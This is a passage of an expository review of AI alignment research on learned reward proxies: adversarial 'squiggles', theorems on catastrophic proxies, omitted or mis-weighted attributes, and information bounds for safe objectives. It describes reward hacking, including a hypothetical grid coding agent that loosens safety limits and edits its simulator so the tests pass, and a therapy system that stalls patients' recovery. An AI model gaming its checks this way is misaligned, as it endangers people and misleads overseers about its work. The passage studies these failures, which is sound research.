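*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the spheres example to alignment. A person looking at the data would soon notice that every point lies exactly 1 or 1.3 from the center, but a network trained on a million points got most of its axes wrong. Davis concludes that, with this kind of training, getting a boundary exactly right is much harder than being right nearly all the time.

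The post concedes that learned systems seem less likely to omit a whole dimension of value, as happens with boredom in Yudkowsky's example of a mind that lacks it. Image generators, for example, don't leave the nostrils off faces. The remaining danger is that a learned model for evaluating actions is accurate in almost every natural case but is then used to guide an enormous search through unnatural ones.

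How serious this is depends on whether more training can remove the errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* traces this question to a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to keep leaving "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano guessed that a network needs to be larger to get every altered image right than to get most of them right. But he thought that with enough capacity and data, adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst small alterations that a search can find, would probably work.

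The sphere experiments partly support Christiano's view. In 2,000 dimensions, a network half the size needed for perfect accuracy had estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one, so near-perfect accuracy took much less capacity. With enough capacity and data, the ellipsoid network was perfect, but the more general network still made errors after training on 50 million points. Neither network had adversarial training.

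Davis leans tentatively toward optimism because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to withstand small alterations and then searched for larger ones that would fool the classifiers. The larger alterations also changed what people saw in the images, while random changes of the same size did not.

One commenter thought adversarial training only treats symptoms, not their cause. It needs a list of the alterations an attacker may make, and there is no obvious list for a superintelligence that can rearrange the world. It also usually assumes that anything close enough to a labeled example has the same label, which is false at a sharp boundary. Asking people to label every doubtful case would be slow, and adversarial examples may fool people too.

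The same commenter had complained that networks rely on fine detail where people rely on overall shape. Another replied that this isn't true of large models, whose mistakes become more like people's as they grow. The evidence comes from images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that their model's preference for shape was closer to people's than any earlier model's. According to figures quoted in the comments, it classified the images by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Size may not be the only cause. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that models trained to match images with text relied less on texture than conventionally trained ones.

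This reply is a weaker answer to Davis than it looks. Nobody selected the test images by searching for the model's worst mistakes, so they show only that its typical mistakes have become more like human ones. The commenter who made the point agreed that adversarial examples still exist in large models.

Others questioned the use of a sphere as the boundary. One commenter argued that whether a business plan makes money can depend on tiny details, so the true boundary may be far more jagged than a sphere. The response was that a learner that puts squiggles on a perfectly smooth boundary will probably also put them on a jagged one, in the wrong places.

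### Real data may have far fewer dimensions

Real data probably don't fill their space evenly in every direction, as the spheres do. A standard photograph in the ImageNet collection consists of 150,528 numbers, but most settings of those numbers look like static. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 26 to 43 variables are enough to describe the collection. In a ball with that many dimensions, only 23% to 35% of the volume is within 1% of the surface.

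The number of examples needed in ordinary learning also depends more on the number of underlying variables than on the number of pixels. Pope and colleagues generated artificial images of dogs and varied the two numbers separately. With more variables, a network needed more examples to reach a given accuracy, while adding pixels made almost no difference.

An optimizer, however, can reach inputs unlike any in the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network classified the image as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. Each image consisted of 3,072 numbers. By one measure, natural images of a single class varied in about 10 dimensions, while the images that an ordinary network placed in the class with that confidence varied in about 3,060. These images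 looked like noise.

Across 18 networks, those that accepted a lower-dimensional set of images tended to withstand attacks better. This is a correlation, but it fits the geometry, since a set that nearly fills the space is close to every point in it. Even the most robust networks accepted images that varied in about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that getting AI systems to behave well across all possible inputs may be harder still. Data with only 30 underlying dimensions helps a learned reward function if the optimizer's outcomes vary in those same 30, but the optimizer may be able to change thousands of others.

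## Can a proxy that is right almost everywhere still lead to the worst outcome?

Yes, it can. In the spheres experiment, a network passed 20 million random tests even though a short search could find its mistakes. A reward function can fail in the same way, and its one mistake may be about the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues worked out how accurate a proxy must be for accuracy alone to rule this out, and proved that in a world with continuous outcomes, it must be perfect.

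### Optimizers and catastrophic proxies

In the model, researchers train an agent and then check whether its proxy g is similar enough to the true reward f, for example by requiring that the two differ on no more than 1% of outcomes. If g passes, they release the agent to optimize the world. The question is whether a proxy that passes can still be catastrophic.

They define an optimizer as a function that takes a proxy, a starting distribution p that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, and a number k ≥ 0 for its optimizing power. It returns a new distribution that must meet four conditions. At k = 0, the distribution is still p. Raising k never lowers the average proxy reward. As k goes to infinity, the probability of an outcome with nearly the highest proxy reward approaches 1, and the average proxy reward approaches its highest value.

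The last two conditions are equivalent when rewards are bounded, as in all of Cross and colleagues' results, but they can differ when rewards have no limit. An optimizer could then raise its average reward by putting a tiny probability on ever more valuable outcomes while leaving almost all the probability on worthless ones.

One example is the Boltzmann optimizer:

$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

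One optimizer multiplies each outcome's starting probability by a factor that grows with the proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Another selects a single top-scoring outcome for any k above 0.

A proxy g is *η-catastrophic* if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer,

$$\limsup_{k \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)] \le \eta$$

As optimizing power grows, the average true reward exceeds η by at most a margin that shrinks to zero. If η is the lowest true reward in the world, g is called *catastrophic*.

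Under this definition, a proxy is not catastrophic if it ruins the world under one optimizer but improves it under another, so people could not make a catastrophic proxy safe by switching optimizers. They would have to limit the optimization itself, as with quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options instead of seeking the maximum.

### A world with finitely many outcomes

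The simplest version has a finite set X of outcomes. Rewards range from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, which is perfect, though X need not contain an outcome with either reward. The check allows the reward functions f and g to disagree by any amount, but on at most a share β of the outcomes.

If the true reward varies and no outcome is perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

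The proof has two cases. If β is below this threshold, the check doesn't allow even one error, so g equals f. If β is at or above it, g can equal f everywhere except at the worst outcome, where g gives a reward of 1. The worst outcome is then the only maximum of g, so every optimizer ends up there.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People want both trains to go straight (aa). Turning only one (ab or ba) causes a delay, and turning both (bb) causes a crash. The table gives the reward for each setting and its probability under a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with all four settings equally likely.

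| Switches | True reward | Proxy reward | Probability at k = 10 | Probability at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.9 | 0.9 | 26% | 0.7% |
| ab | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| ba | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| bb (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 70% | 99.3% |

The average true reward falls from 0.5 with no optimization to 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50, although the proxy is correct on three of the four settings and ranks those three correctly. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them could still be catastrophic.

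This happens in the running example. If x is rounded to two decimals, there are 1,001 outcomes. The proxy with its edge at 7.01 is wrong about only one of them, x = 7.01, which has the lowest true reward.

A low initial probability only delays the crash. If the crash starts with a probability of one in a million and aa starts out almost certain, the two become equally likely when k reaches about 138.

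How soon the harm appears depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a world of five outputs, and the largest overestimate is 0.9 for both. The first proxy overrates two low-quality outputs that are rare at the start. As optimization gets stronger, the average true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The second proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

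### When some outcomes are perfect

A catastrophic proxy needs more errors if some outcomes are perfect. Let N be the number of perfect outcomes, and suppose the true reward takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy then exists exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{N + 1}{|X|}$$

The threshold is higher because no reward can exceed 1. If a proxy gives the crash a reward of 1, the crash only ties with the perfect outcomes, and some optimizer might settle on one of those. To be catastrophic, the proxy must also give every perfect outcome a reward below 1. If aa had a true reward of 1 in the railway example, the proxy would have to be wrong about both aa and bb, and the threshold would rise from a quarter to a half.

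If 100,000 of a million outcomes are perfect, a proxy needs 100,001 errors to be catastrophic. But after a single error that gives the crash a reward of 1, an optimizer that breaks ties badly could still choose the crash. With the same error, a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with equal probabilities would end up there only about once in 100,000 times.

### Continuous worlds and the thin spike

The second version has infinitely many outcomes. Each is a point in a cube with sides of length 1 in n dimensions, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both f and g are continuous, and each reaches 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere. The check allows small differences everywhere and large ones rarely:

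$$\Pr_{x \sim p_S}\big[\,|g(x) - f(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta$$

Here p_S is the sampling distribution, α is the tolerance and β is the allowed rate of larger disagreements. Cross and colleagues prove that for every such f on a cube of any dimension, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes the check.

The proof builds the proxy from f. In a one-dimensional example with f(x) = x, the worst outcome is x = 0. The sampling distribution is uniform, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

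We first raise every reward below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every reward above 0.95 to 0.95. No reward changes by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance, and none is now above 0.95. Next, we add a spike at the worst outcome, so that the proxy climbs in a straight line from 0.05 at x = 0.003 to 1 at x = 0. Finally, we add a downward spike that reaches 0 at some other point, such as x = 0.5, and extends 0.003 to either side. We need this second spike only because the model requires g to take the value 0 somewhere.

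The two functions differ by more than 0.1 only inside the spikes, which cover 0.9% of the range, so the proxy counts as right almost everywhere. The proxy's only maximum is at x = 0. In higher dimensions the spikes become cones, and the same steps work.

The spike has little effect on a weak optimizer. If a Boltzmann optimizer starts from the uniform distribution, the average true reward is about 0.95 at k = 50, 0.90 at k = 100, 0.13 at k = 200 and 0.002 at k = 300. The spike is so narrow that a moderately strong optimizer still puts most of its probability on the wide plateau of good outcomes at the other end. The spike's small advantage in height outweighs its narrowness only when k is large.

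Better sampling limits how wide a spike can be and still pass, but it doesn't rule spikes out. Suppose the researchers, worried about the worst outcomes, draw half of their samples from the 1% of the range next to x = 0. A proxy whose spikes extend only 0.0001 from their tips still passes. A thin enough spike can pass under any sampling distribution with a density, because it gives very little probability to a small enough region around any point.

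A sampling distribution can also put positive probability on a single point. If the researchers always test the one worst outcome, the proxy has to be nearly correct there and can't be fully catastrophic. But the proxy can still have a spike right next to that outcome, so η-catastrophic proxies exist for every η above 0. A fixed list of test outcomes has the same weakness, since a thin enough spike fits between any two of them.

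The true reward in this example is a straight line, and only the proxy has a cliff. Cross and colleagues concede that their construction is not particularly natural, and the theorem does not address how often training would produce anything like it.

The result depends on a check that counts how often the proxy is badly wrong. A limit of ε on the largest error would be much safer, because it would keep the loss within the 2ε derived earlier. But sampling can't establish that limit unless the researchers already know something about how fast the two functions can change between samples.

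### Leaving out something people value

A proxy can also fail because it ignores part of what people want, as Alice's proxy ignored lava. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model this kind of omission. An outcome is a list of attributes, such as revenue or diversity. The true reward is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute uses resources, and the total used can't exceed a limit. Every attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes but ignores at least one.

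Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The true reward is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, for a true reward of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement quality, the true reward first climbs to its maximum of 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. They found the same eventual decline for every pair of attributes the proxy could include.

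The loss here is moderate because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The paper's main theorem covers cases where they can fall much further, and it depends on a condition called *compactness*. This condition requires that, for every level u, the outcomes that fit the budget and whose true reward is at least u form a closed and bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction then either exceeds the budget or lowers the true reward below u. If the condition holds, then for every proxy that omits an attribute and every level u, however low, optimization pushes the true reward to u or below, provided the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. If the condition fails, this result doesn't hold for at least one such proxy.

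An example from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), makes the condition concrete. The true reward is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best outcome is x = y = 3.32, with a true reward of 6.64. If y can't fall below 0, the optimizer ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true reward of 4.25. If y can fall to −100, the optimizer ends at x = 4.32 and y = −100, with a true reward of −95.7. Lowering y from 0 to −100 raises x by only 0.07, but the optimizer will lower y by any amount for any gain in x.

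Neth also gives a case in which compactness fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which people value twice as much. The optimizer can lower x without limit, and the true reward keeps rising. The theorem therefore requires tradeoffs that eventually lower the true reward. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account, this happens when extra units of an attribute become less valuable or require giving up more of the other attributes.

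### Fixing an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* also describes two ways to avoid this result. One is to prevent the optimizer from changing anything the proxy omits. In Neth's example, an optimizer that starts at x = y = 3 and must keep y at 3 raises x to 3.58. The true reward rises from 6 to 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64.

The other remedy is to keep replacing the proxy. People include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, let the optimizer make a small improvement, then choose again. This guarantees progress only if the optimizer moves slowly and doesn't waste resources. If it can destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest course is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, provided that each new proxy includes both the attributes that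 currently matter most relative to the resources they require and those that matter least.

Both remedies require a lot of knowledge. One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, pointed out that the world changes by itself. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, a system that must hold the height constant would keep cutting the tree. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, and that choosing the right attributes at every step would require those measurements.

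### How far the 2020 result reaches

Another NeurIPS reviewer found the setting too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement-learning problem and thought the paper overstated its generality. The reviewer thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that more of every attribute is always better. The reviewer also restated the main theorem as the near-truism that going arbitrarily far does unlimited harm unless it is possible to go arbitrarily far without unlimited harm. The reviewer still liked the thought experiment and raised the paper's score after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to simplify it.

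The first of Neth's two more specific objections to the theorem is that its harm depends on low floors. In the example with the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and a floor of 0, an optimizer that starts at x = y = 2 raises the true reward from 4 to 4.25, even though the proxy ignores y. The theorem implies a terrible result only if y can fall much further. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier draft of the paper, includes the floor in the theorem but discusses only compactness as the key criterion. The later version lists the low floor as a second criterion.

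Neth also objects that compactness excludes any true reward with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail for such rewards too. Passing x + y through the logistic function would put every reward between 0 and 1. Compactness would then fail, but the best outcome would still be x = y = 3.32 and the optimizer would still end up at y = 0.

Neth proposes two conditions that avoid both problems. *Minimal Balance* requires that every outcome with the highest true reward has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Optimizing the proxy then can't reach the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible outcome with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy for long enough then makes things worse than doing nothing.

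Minimal Balance holds in the example wherever the optimizer starts, because the best outcome has y well above 0. Every outcome with y = 0 is worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the optimizer starts at x = y = 3, where the true reward is 6, but fails if it starts at x = y = 2, where the true reward is 4. Neth's own illustration is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may gain from publishing many more papers that are slightly less significant, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for the loss.

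These conditions also address part of the reviewer's complaint. The proof that omitted attributes end at their floors requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it includes, but it doesn't require the true reward to rise with them. So, as Neth notes, the result also covers a proxy that measures something merely correlated with what people want. Suppose people care only about x, and the proxy measures only y because the two have usually risen together. Under a fixed budget, a strong enough optimizer puts everything into y and drives x to its floor.

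Neth's results, like the theorem, are about the long run. They don't show how soon the damage begins, and an optimizer that stops early may do some good.

### Including everything but weighing it wrongly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied only proxies that leave something out. Neth points out that a proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply. For example, people who don't know how much x and y matter might just add them together.

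Cross and colleagues analyze this kind of proxy, which they call a *tradeoff proxy*, in the third version of their model. The true reward f and the proxy g both rise with every attribute and may differ only in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Such a proxy would pass a check that tested only whether the agent cares about everything people care about.

The result depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where any increase in one attribute requires a decrease in another. If the attributes have bounded ranges, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true reward of η or less. The worst outcome a tradeoff proxy can guarantee is therefore the point on the frontier with the lowest true reward.

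A proxy that rises with every attribute can't have its maximum below the frontier, because more of some attribute would still be possible there and would raise the proxy. This gives people some protection. But Cross and colleagues show that, for any chosen point on the frontier, they can construct such a proxy with its only maximum at that point.

Their example is a restaurant run by an agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Let m be meals in hundreds and s be satisfaction, with m² + s² ≤ 100 and neither below zero. Suppose people value m + 3s. The best outcome is m = 3.2 and s = 9.5, worth 31.6. Suppose the agent instead maximizes the proxy m + s²/40, which also rises with both attributes. The proxy's maximum is at m = 10 and s = 0, where the restaurant serves a thousand meals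 and customer satisfaction is zero. The true reward there is 10, the lowest on the frontier.

That outcome is bad but not the worst possible, because serving nothing at all would be worth 0. A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic only if the worst outcome is on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that some pair of true reward and proxy makes this happen exactly when the world contains an outcome with no others above or below it, where one outcome is above another if it has at least as much of every attribute and more of at least one. They consider such worlds possible but not very natural, and give the example of a region shaped like a tilted rhombus.

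A simpler case is a worker who has to divide exactly ten hours between two tasks, with a hours on the first and b on the second. Every division is on the frontier, since more time for one task means less for the other. If the true reward is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, a worker who maximizes the proxy spends all ten hours on the second task. The true reward is then 10, the lowest possible and half the maximum.

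### Is a sharp boundary needed for failure?

A proxy can lead to the worst outcome even when the true reward has no sharp boundary. The ten-hour example uses two straight-line functions, neither of them steep, but its proxy disagrees with the true reward about most outcomes. If the proxy is right almost everywhere, whether a sharp boundary is necessary depends on the number of dimensions.

In one dimension, a proxy that is right almost everywhere can lead to a nearly worst outcome only if the proxy or the true reward is steep somewhere. Suppose both functions run from 0 to 1, and the optimizer picks an outcome whose true reward is nearly 1 below the best. The proxy must then be wrong by nearly 0.5 at either that outcome or the best one. If errors above 0.1 are allowed on only 1% of an input interval of length 1, the error must grow from 0.1 to nearly 0.5 within a distance of 0.01. That is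 an average slope of at least about 40, which requires at least one of the two functions to be steep there. In the running example, both functions have a cliff, in slightly different places, while in the spike construction only the proxy is steep.

In many dimensions, this can happen even when neither the true reward nor the proxy is sharp. Take a cube with sides of length 1 in 100 dimensions, and let the true reward be one-fifth of the distance from the center, so that it rises from 0 at the center to 1 at the corners. Let the proxy be identical except within 2 units of the center, where it climbs from 0.4 to 1.1 as the distance shrinks to zero. Its slope there is 0.35, compared with 0.2 for the true reward, so it forms a broad hill rather than a spike. Nearly all the volume of the cube is farther out, so fewer than one random outcome in 500 million falls on the hill. But a strong enough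 optimizer of the proxy still goes to the center, which is the worst outcome in the cube.

A sharp boundary in the true reward shortens the distance an optimizer has to move to do serious harm. If the true reward never changes faster than some slope K, moving a distance D from the best outcome lowers it by at most K times D. In the 100-dimensional cube, the optimizer has to travel 5 units from a corner to the center before it loses everything, and someone watching the true reward could see it falling. In the running example, by contrast, moving from 7 to 7.01 lowers the true reward by almost 20 points.

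## How likely is training to produce a catastrophic proxy?

Nobody has a good estimate. The proofs that a nearly perfect proxy can be catastrophic don't show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict accuracy check to be well aligned. They point out that calculating the chance of catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce.

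A proxy's accuracy can't replace that distribution in estimating the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a world has a million outcomes, the best worth 0.9 and only one worth 0, the lowest reward. Training copies the true reward except at one randomly chosen outcome, which gets a random reward between 0 and 1. The proxy is catastrophic only if the error falls on the worst outcome and raises its reward above 0.9, which has a one in ten million chance of happening. Now suppose that half the outcomes are worth 0 and that training makes 100 such errors. The proxy is still correct for 99.99% of outcomes, but at least one error almost certainly exceeds 0.9, and there is about a 50% chance that the highest one belongs to an outcome worth 0, making the proxy catastrophic.

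If rewards have no upper limit, the sizes of the errors matter too. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Outcomes with a proxy reward of 10 then have an average true reward of 5, so optimizing the proxy helps. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results for errors with heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme true rewards. The highest proxy rewards then come mostly from errors, and further optimization becomes useless or harmful.

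### A preference for simple functions

Cross and colleagues suggest a *simplicity prior*, a distribution that gives more probability to functions with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, each extra bit of description halves the probability. They cite evidence that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions.

When two proxies agree on all the training data, the data can't change their relative probabilities, so those depend entirely on the prior. A simplicity prior's penalty for a thin spike need not grow with the number of outcomes, because "the true reward, except that the worst outcome gets 1" describes a spike and adds the same few words however many outcomes there are. Specifying the spike's position among a million outcomes would instead take about 20 bits, making it about a million times less probable. A trained network could hardly use the shorter description, because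 it would have to search every outcome for the worst one, and a prior that counts only description length doesn't account for that computation.

Cross and colleagues also object to their own suggestion because the length of a description depends on the language. In the formal theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A different machine can make a given function's probability as large or as small as one likes. In the running example, an edge at 7 has a shorter description than an edge at 7.01 in ordinary decimals, but a longer one in a language whose unit of length is 7.01. The length of a program that translates between two languages limits how far their probabilities can differ, but a 100-bit translator still allows a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. To get a result, someone would have to work out which language the training process resembles.

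### A world where most outcomes are worthless

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) put a distribution on true rewards and environments and ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe. Their results concern *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it.

Marklund and colleagues picture a world in which nearly all outcomes are worth about 0, with rare spikes toward 1 or −1. Present conditions are well above 0. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want tends to leave those conditions alone. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over. But a superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary function, and the result would probably be worth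 about 0. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between 0 and the value of present conditions, and call an average true reward below it catastrophic, which is a milder standard than Cross and colleagues' definition.

Marklund and colleagues give the practical example of a coding agent for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. The designers could patch this fault once they saw it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

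A small calculation shows why a safe objective might need so much information. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest are worth 0. The agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach any particular outcome, and the designer doesn't know which ones it can reach. Pointing to one safe outcome takes about 10 bits, but the agent almost certainly can't reach it. Listing a million safe outcomes takes about 10 million bits, and the agent still has only a 63% chance of being able to reach any of them. If it can't, it picks an outcome that the designer never considered, which is almost certainly unsafe.

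Their theorem gives a general minimum for the information I, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

Here v is the safety threshold, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The quantity u is the average true reward that results from maximizing an unrelated reward function, plus half the standard deviation of that true reward. If the proxy contains less information than this bound, an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy falls below the safety threshold on average.

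In the list example, with a threshold of 0.63, the minimum is about 2.8 million bits. That is only 350 kilobytes, but each comparison conveys at most one bit, so reaching the minimum with comparisons alone would take at least 2.8 million of them.

Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers. They say that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure looks too high, because the bracketed part of the formula depends on how many bits it takes to find *some* safe outcome, not on how many it takes to write one out in full. If safe outcomes in the list example were a million times rarer, the minimum would rise only to about 9 million bits. For the bracketed part alone to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of a trillion.

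### What the result assumes about independence

The factor 1/p comes from the assumption that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals. The designer has to write the whole objective without knowing what the agent will be able to do. A designer who did know could name one safe outcome the agent can reach, which would reduce the 10 million bits in the list example to about 10.

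Real reward learning violates this assumption at least partly. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, collected comparisons during training, so people judged behavior the system could actually produce. But nobody can compare outcomes that only a much more capable system could bring about, and for those the assumption may be close to true. Marklund and colleagues agree that fixing the objective in advance is a poor strategy. They suggest that an agent could keep updating its proxy by taking feedback as it acts and asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

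The theorem also assumes that what the agent can bring about is unrelated to what is good. This is doubtful because people probably value many conditions similar to present ones, and these are also among the easiest to bring about.

The third assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about any other. The running example violates this assumption because the position of one edge, which takes about 10 bits to specify, determines the rewards of all 1,001 rounded outcomes. Marklund and colleagues recognize the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the chance of reaching a group.

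They argue that this hardly helps, because an agent can usually reach either all of a set of similar outcomes or none of them. If that were always true in a deterministic world, reaching a group would be no easier than reaching one of its members. The claim seems less plausible for broad groups. If a single group contained every future in which the grid runs without a blackout, a capable agent could nearly always reach some member of it, and the minimum would fall to a few bits. The minimum therefore depends on how far human values generalize from one outcome to another, which the theorem takes as given.

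### Limiting the agent's capability

If a safe objective needs more information than anyone can supply, the remaining option with a fixed objective is to limit the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply about the true reward, some proxy within that limit does better than the uninformed starting point if the optimization is weak enough. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that some policies that look equally good in advance differ in how good they really are.

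The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus independent noise. The noise is as likely to favor a worse policy as a better one, so optimizing the proxy slightly improves the policy a little on average. This is also an existence proof, so it doesn't show that a learned proxy has such well-behaved errors, or how far one can optimize the proxy before the gains turn into losses. In the running example, keeping the best of 1,000 candidates was still an improvement, while keeping the best of 100,000 was a disaster.

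In practice, developers weaken optimization by keeping a system close to its original behavior or by stopping training early. Both methods also limit the good the system can do. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a trained and frozen system behaves as if it were maximizing a fixed objective. If it doesn't, the theorem doesn't apply.

### Rewarding a step along the way

Reward learning can also make systematic errors, which may be more likely to lead to disaster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by the same three researchers, studies one such error in the three-state world that the earlier stepping-stone example came from. The agent usually waits in a common state worth 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth M, before returning to the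 common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 200. An agent that always moves on spends most of its time waiting, but its average true reward is 1.95, the best possible. Now let an otherwise correct proxy give the intermediate step a reward of q instead of −1. The agent stays at that step forever if

$$q > \frac{\varepsilon M}{1+\varepsilon}$$

which here is 1.98. With q = 1.9, the agent still pursues the goal and earns an average true reward of 1.95. With q = 2, which is 1% of the goal's reward, it stays at the step and earns −1, the worst average possible. The sharp boundary here is in the proxy's settings. A change of 0.1 in one number reverses the agent's behavior.

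The error arises when a learner confuses a state's reward with its *value*, which also counts the rewards that the state leads to later. For example, someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. In the toy environment, the intermediate step is unpleasant but has a very high value because the goal is one move away. With these numbers, a proxy that is 98% reward and 2% value is enough to keep the agent at that step.

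Standard reward learning tends to produce this mixture. People comparing two short clips may judge them partly by how promising the endings look, but the standard method assumes that they add up only the rewards within each clip. As a result, the learned reward in the paper's example matches each state's value. The paper proves that the match is exact, apart from a constant, if people judge by rewards plus the value of the final state, the data are unlimited, and the comparisons are between single moves from the same state and link all the states. Longer clips produce a blend of reward and value, which can be just as harmful.

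A small amount of this confusion can do so much damage only if the environment has two properties. The agent can't visit high-reward states often, and it can easily revisit some state with a high value but a reward well below average. The paper's hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A cured patient leaves, so the system gets no more reward from them. If the proxy rewards each short success, the system may get the most proxy reward by having patients repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

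Confusing value with reward is a more natural error than putting a thin spike at the worst outcome. It follows from how people plausibly make choices and from an assumption built into the standard method, and collecting more of the same comparisons only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Nothing in ordinary training pushes a proxy to put a spike at the worst outcome, and a few examples in the right place would remove it.

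But the proof covers only the three-state world, and the paper concedes that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The likelihood also depends heavily on what people's judgments reflect. Knox and colleagues, whom the paper cites, studied a learner that ends up rewarding each action according to how it compares with the best available action. If those comparisons are exact, the best behavior stays the same, but they found that approximations led to poor results.

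### When the data fit two reward functions

Training can also fail without any systematic error, because the data don't show which of two reward functions is correct. Statisticians use a *two-point lower bound* to calculate how much loss this uncertainty must cause for any learning method.

Suppose the true reward is either the running example, which drops by 20 points past x = 7, or simply x all the way to 10. The two differ only past 7. If the samples follow a bell curve centered on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, about one in 32,000 falls there, and 10,000 samples all miss the region 73% of the time. When they do, the learner has the same data whether or not the drop exists. Choosing 10 loses 17 points relative to the best choice if the drop exists, and choosing 7 loses 3 points if it doesn't. The learner minimizes its worst-case average loss by choosing 10 with a probability of 15%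 and 7 otherwise, which loses 2.55 points on average either way. Since the samples miss the region 73% of the time, every learner must lose at least about 1.9 points on average under one of the two functions.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, applies the method to noisy answers about a rarely met region. Let α be the share of examples that fall in the region, γ the average reward at stake there, and ½ + δ the probability that an answer favors the better option. After n random examples, the worst-case loss is at least

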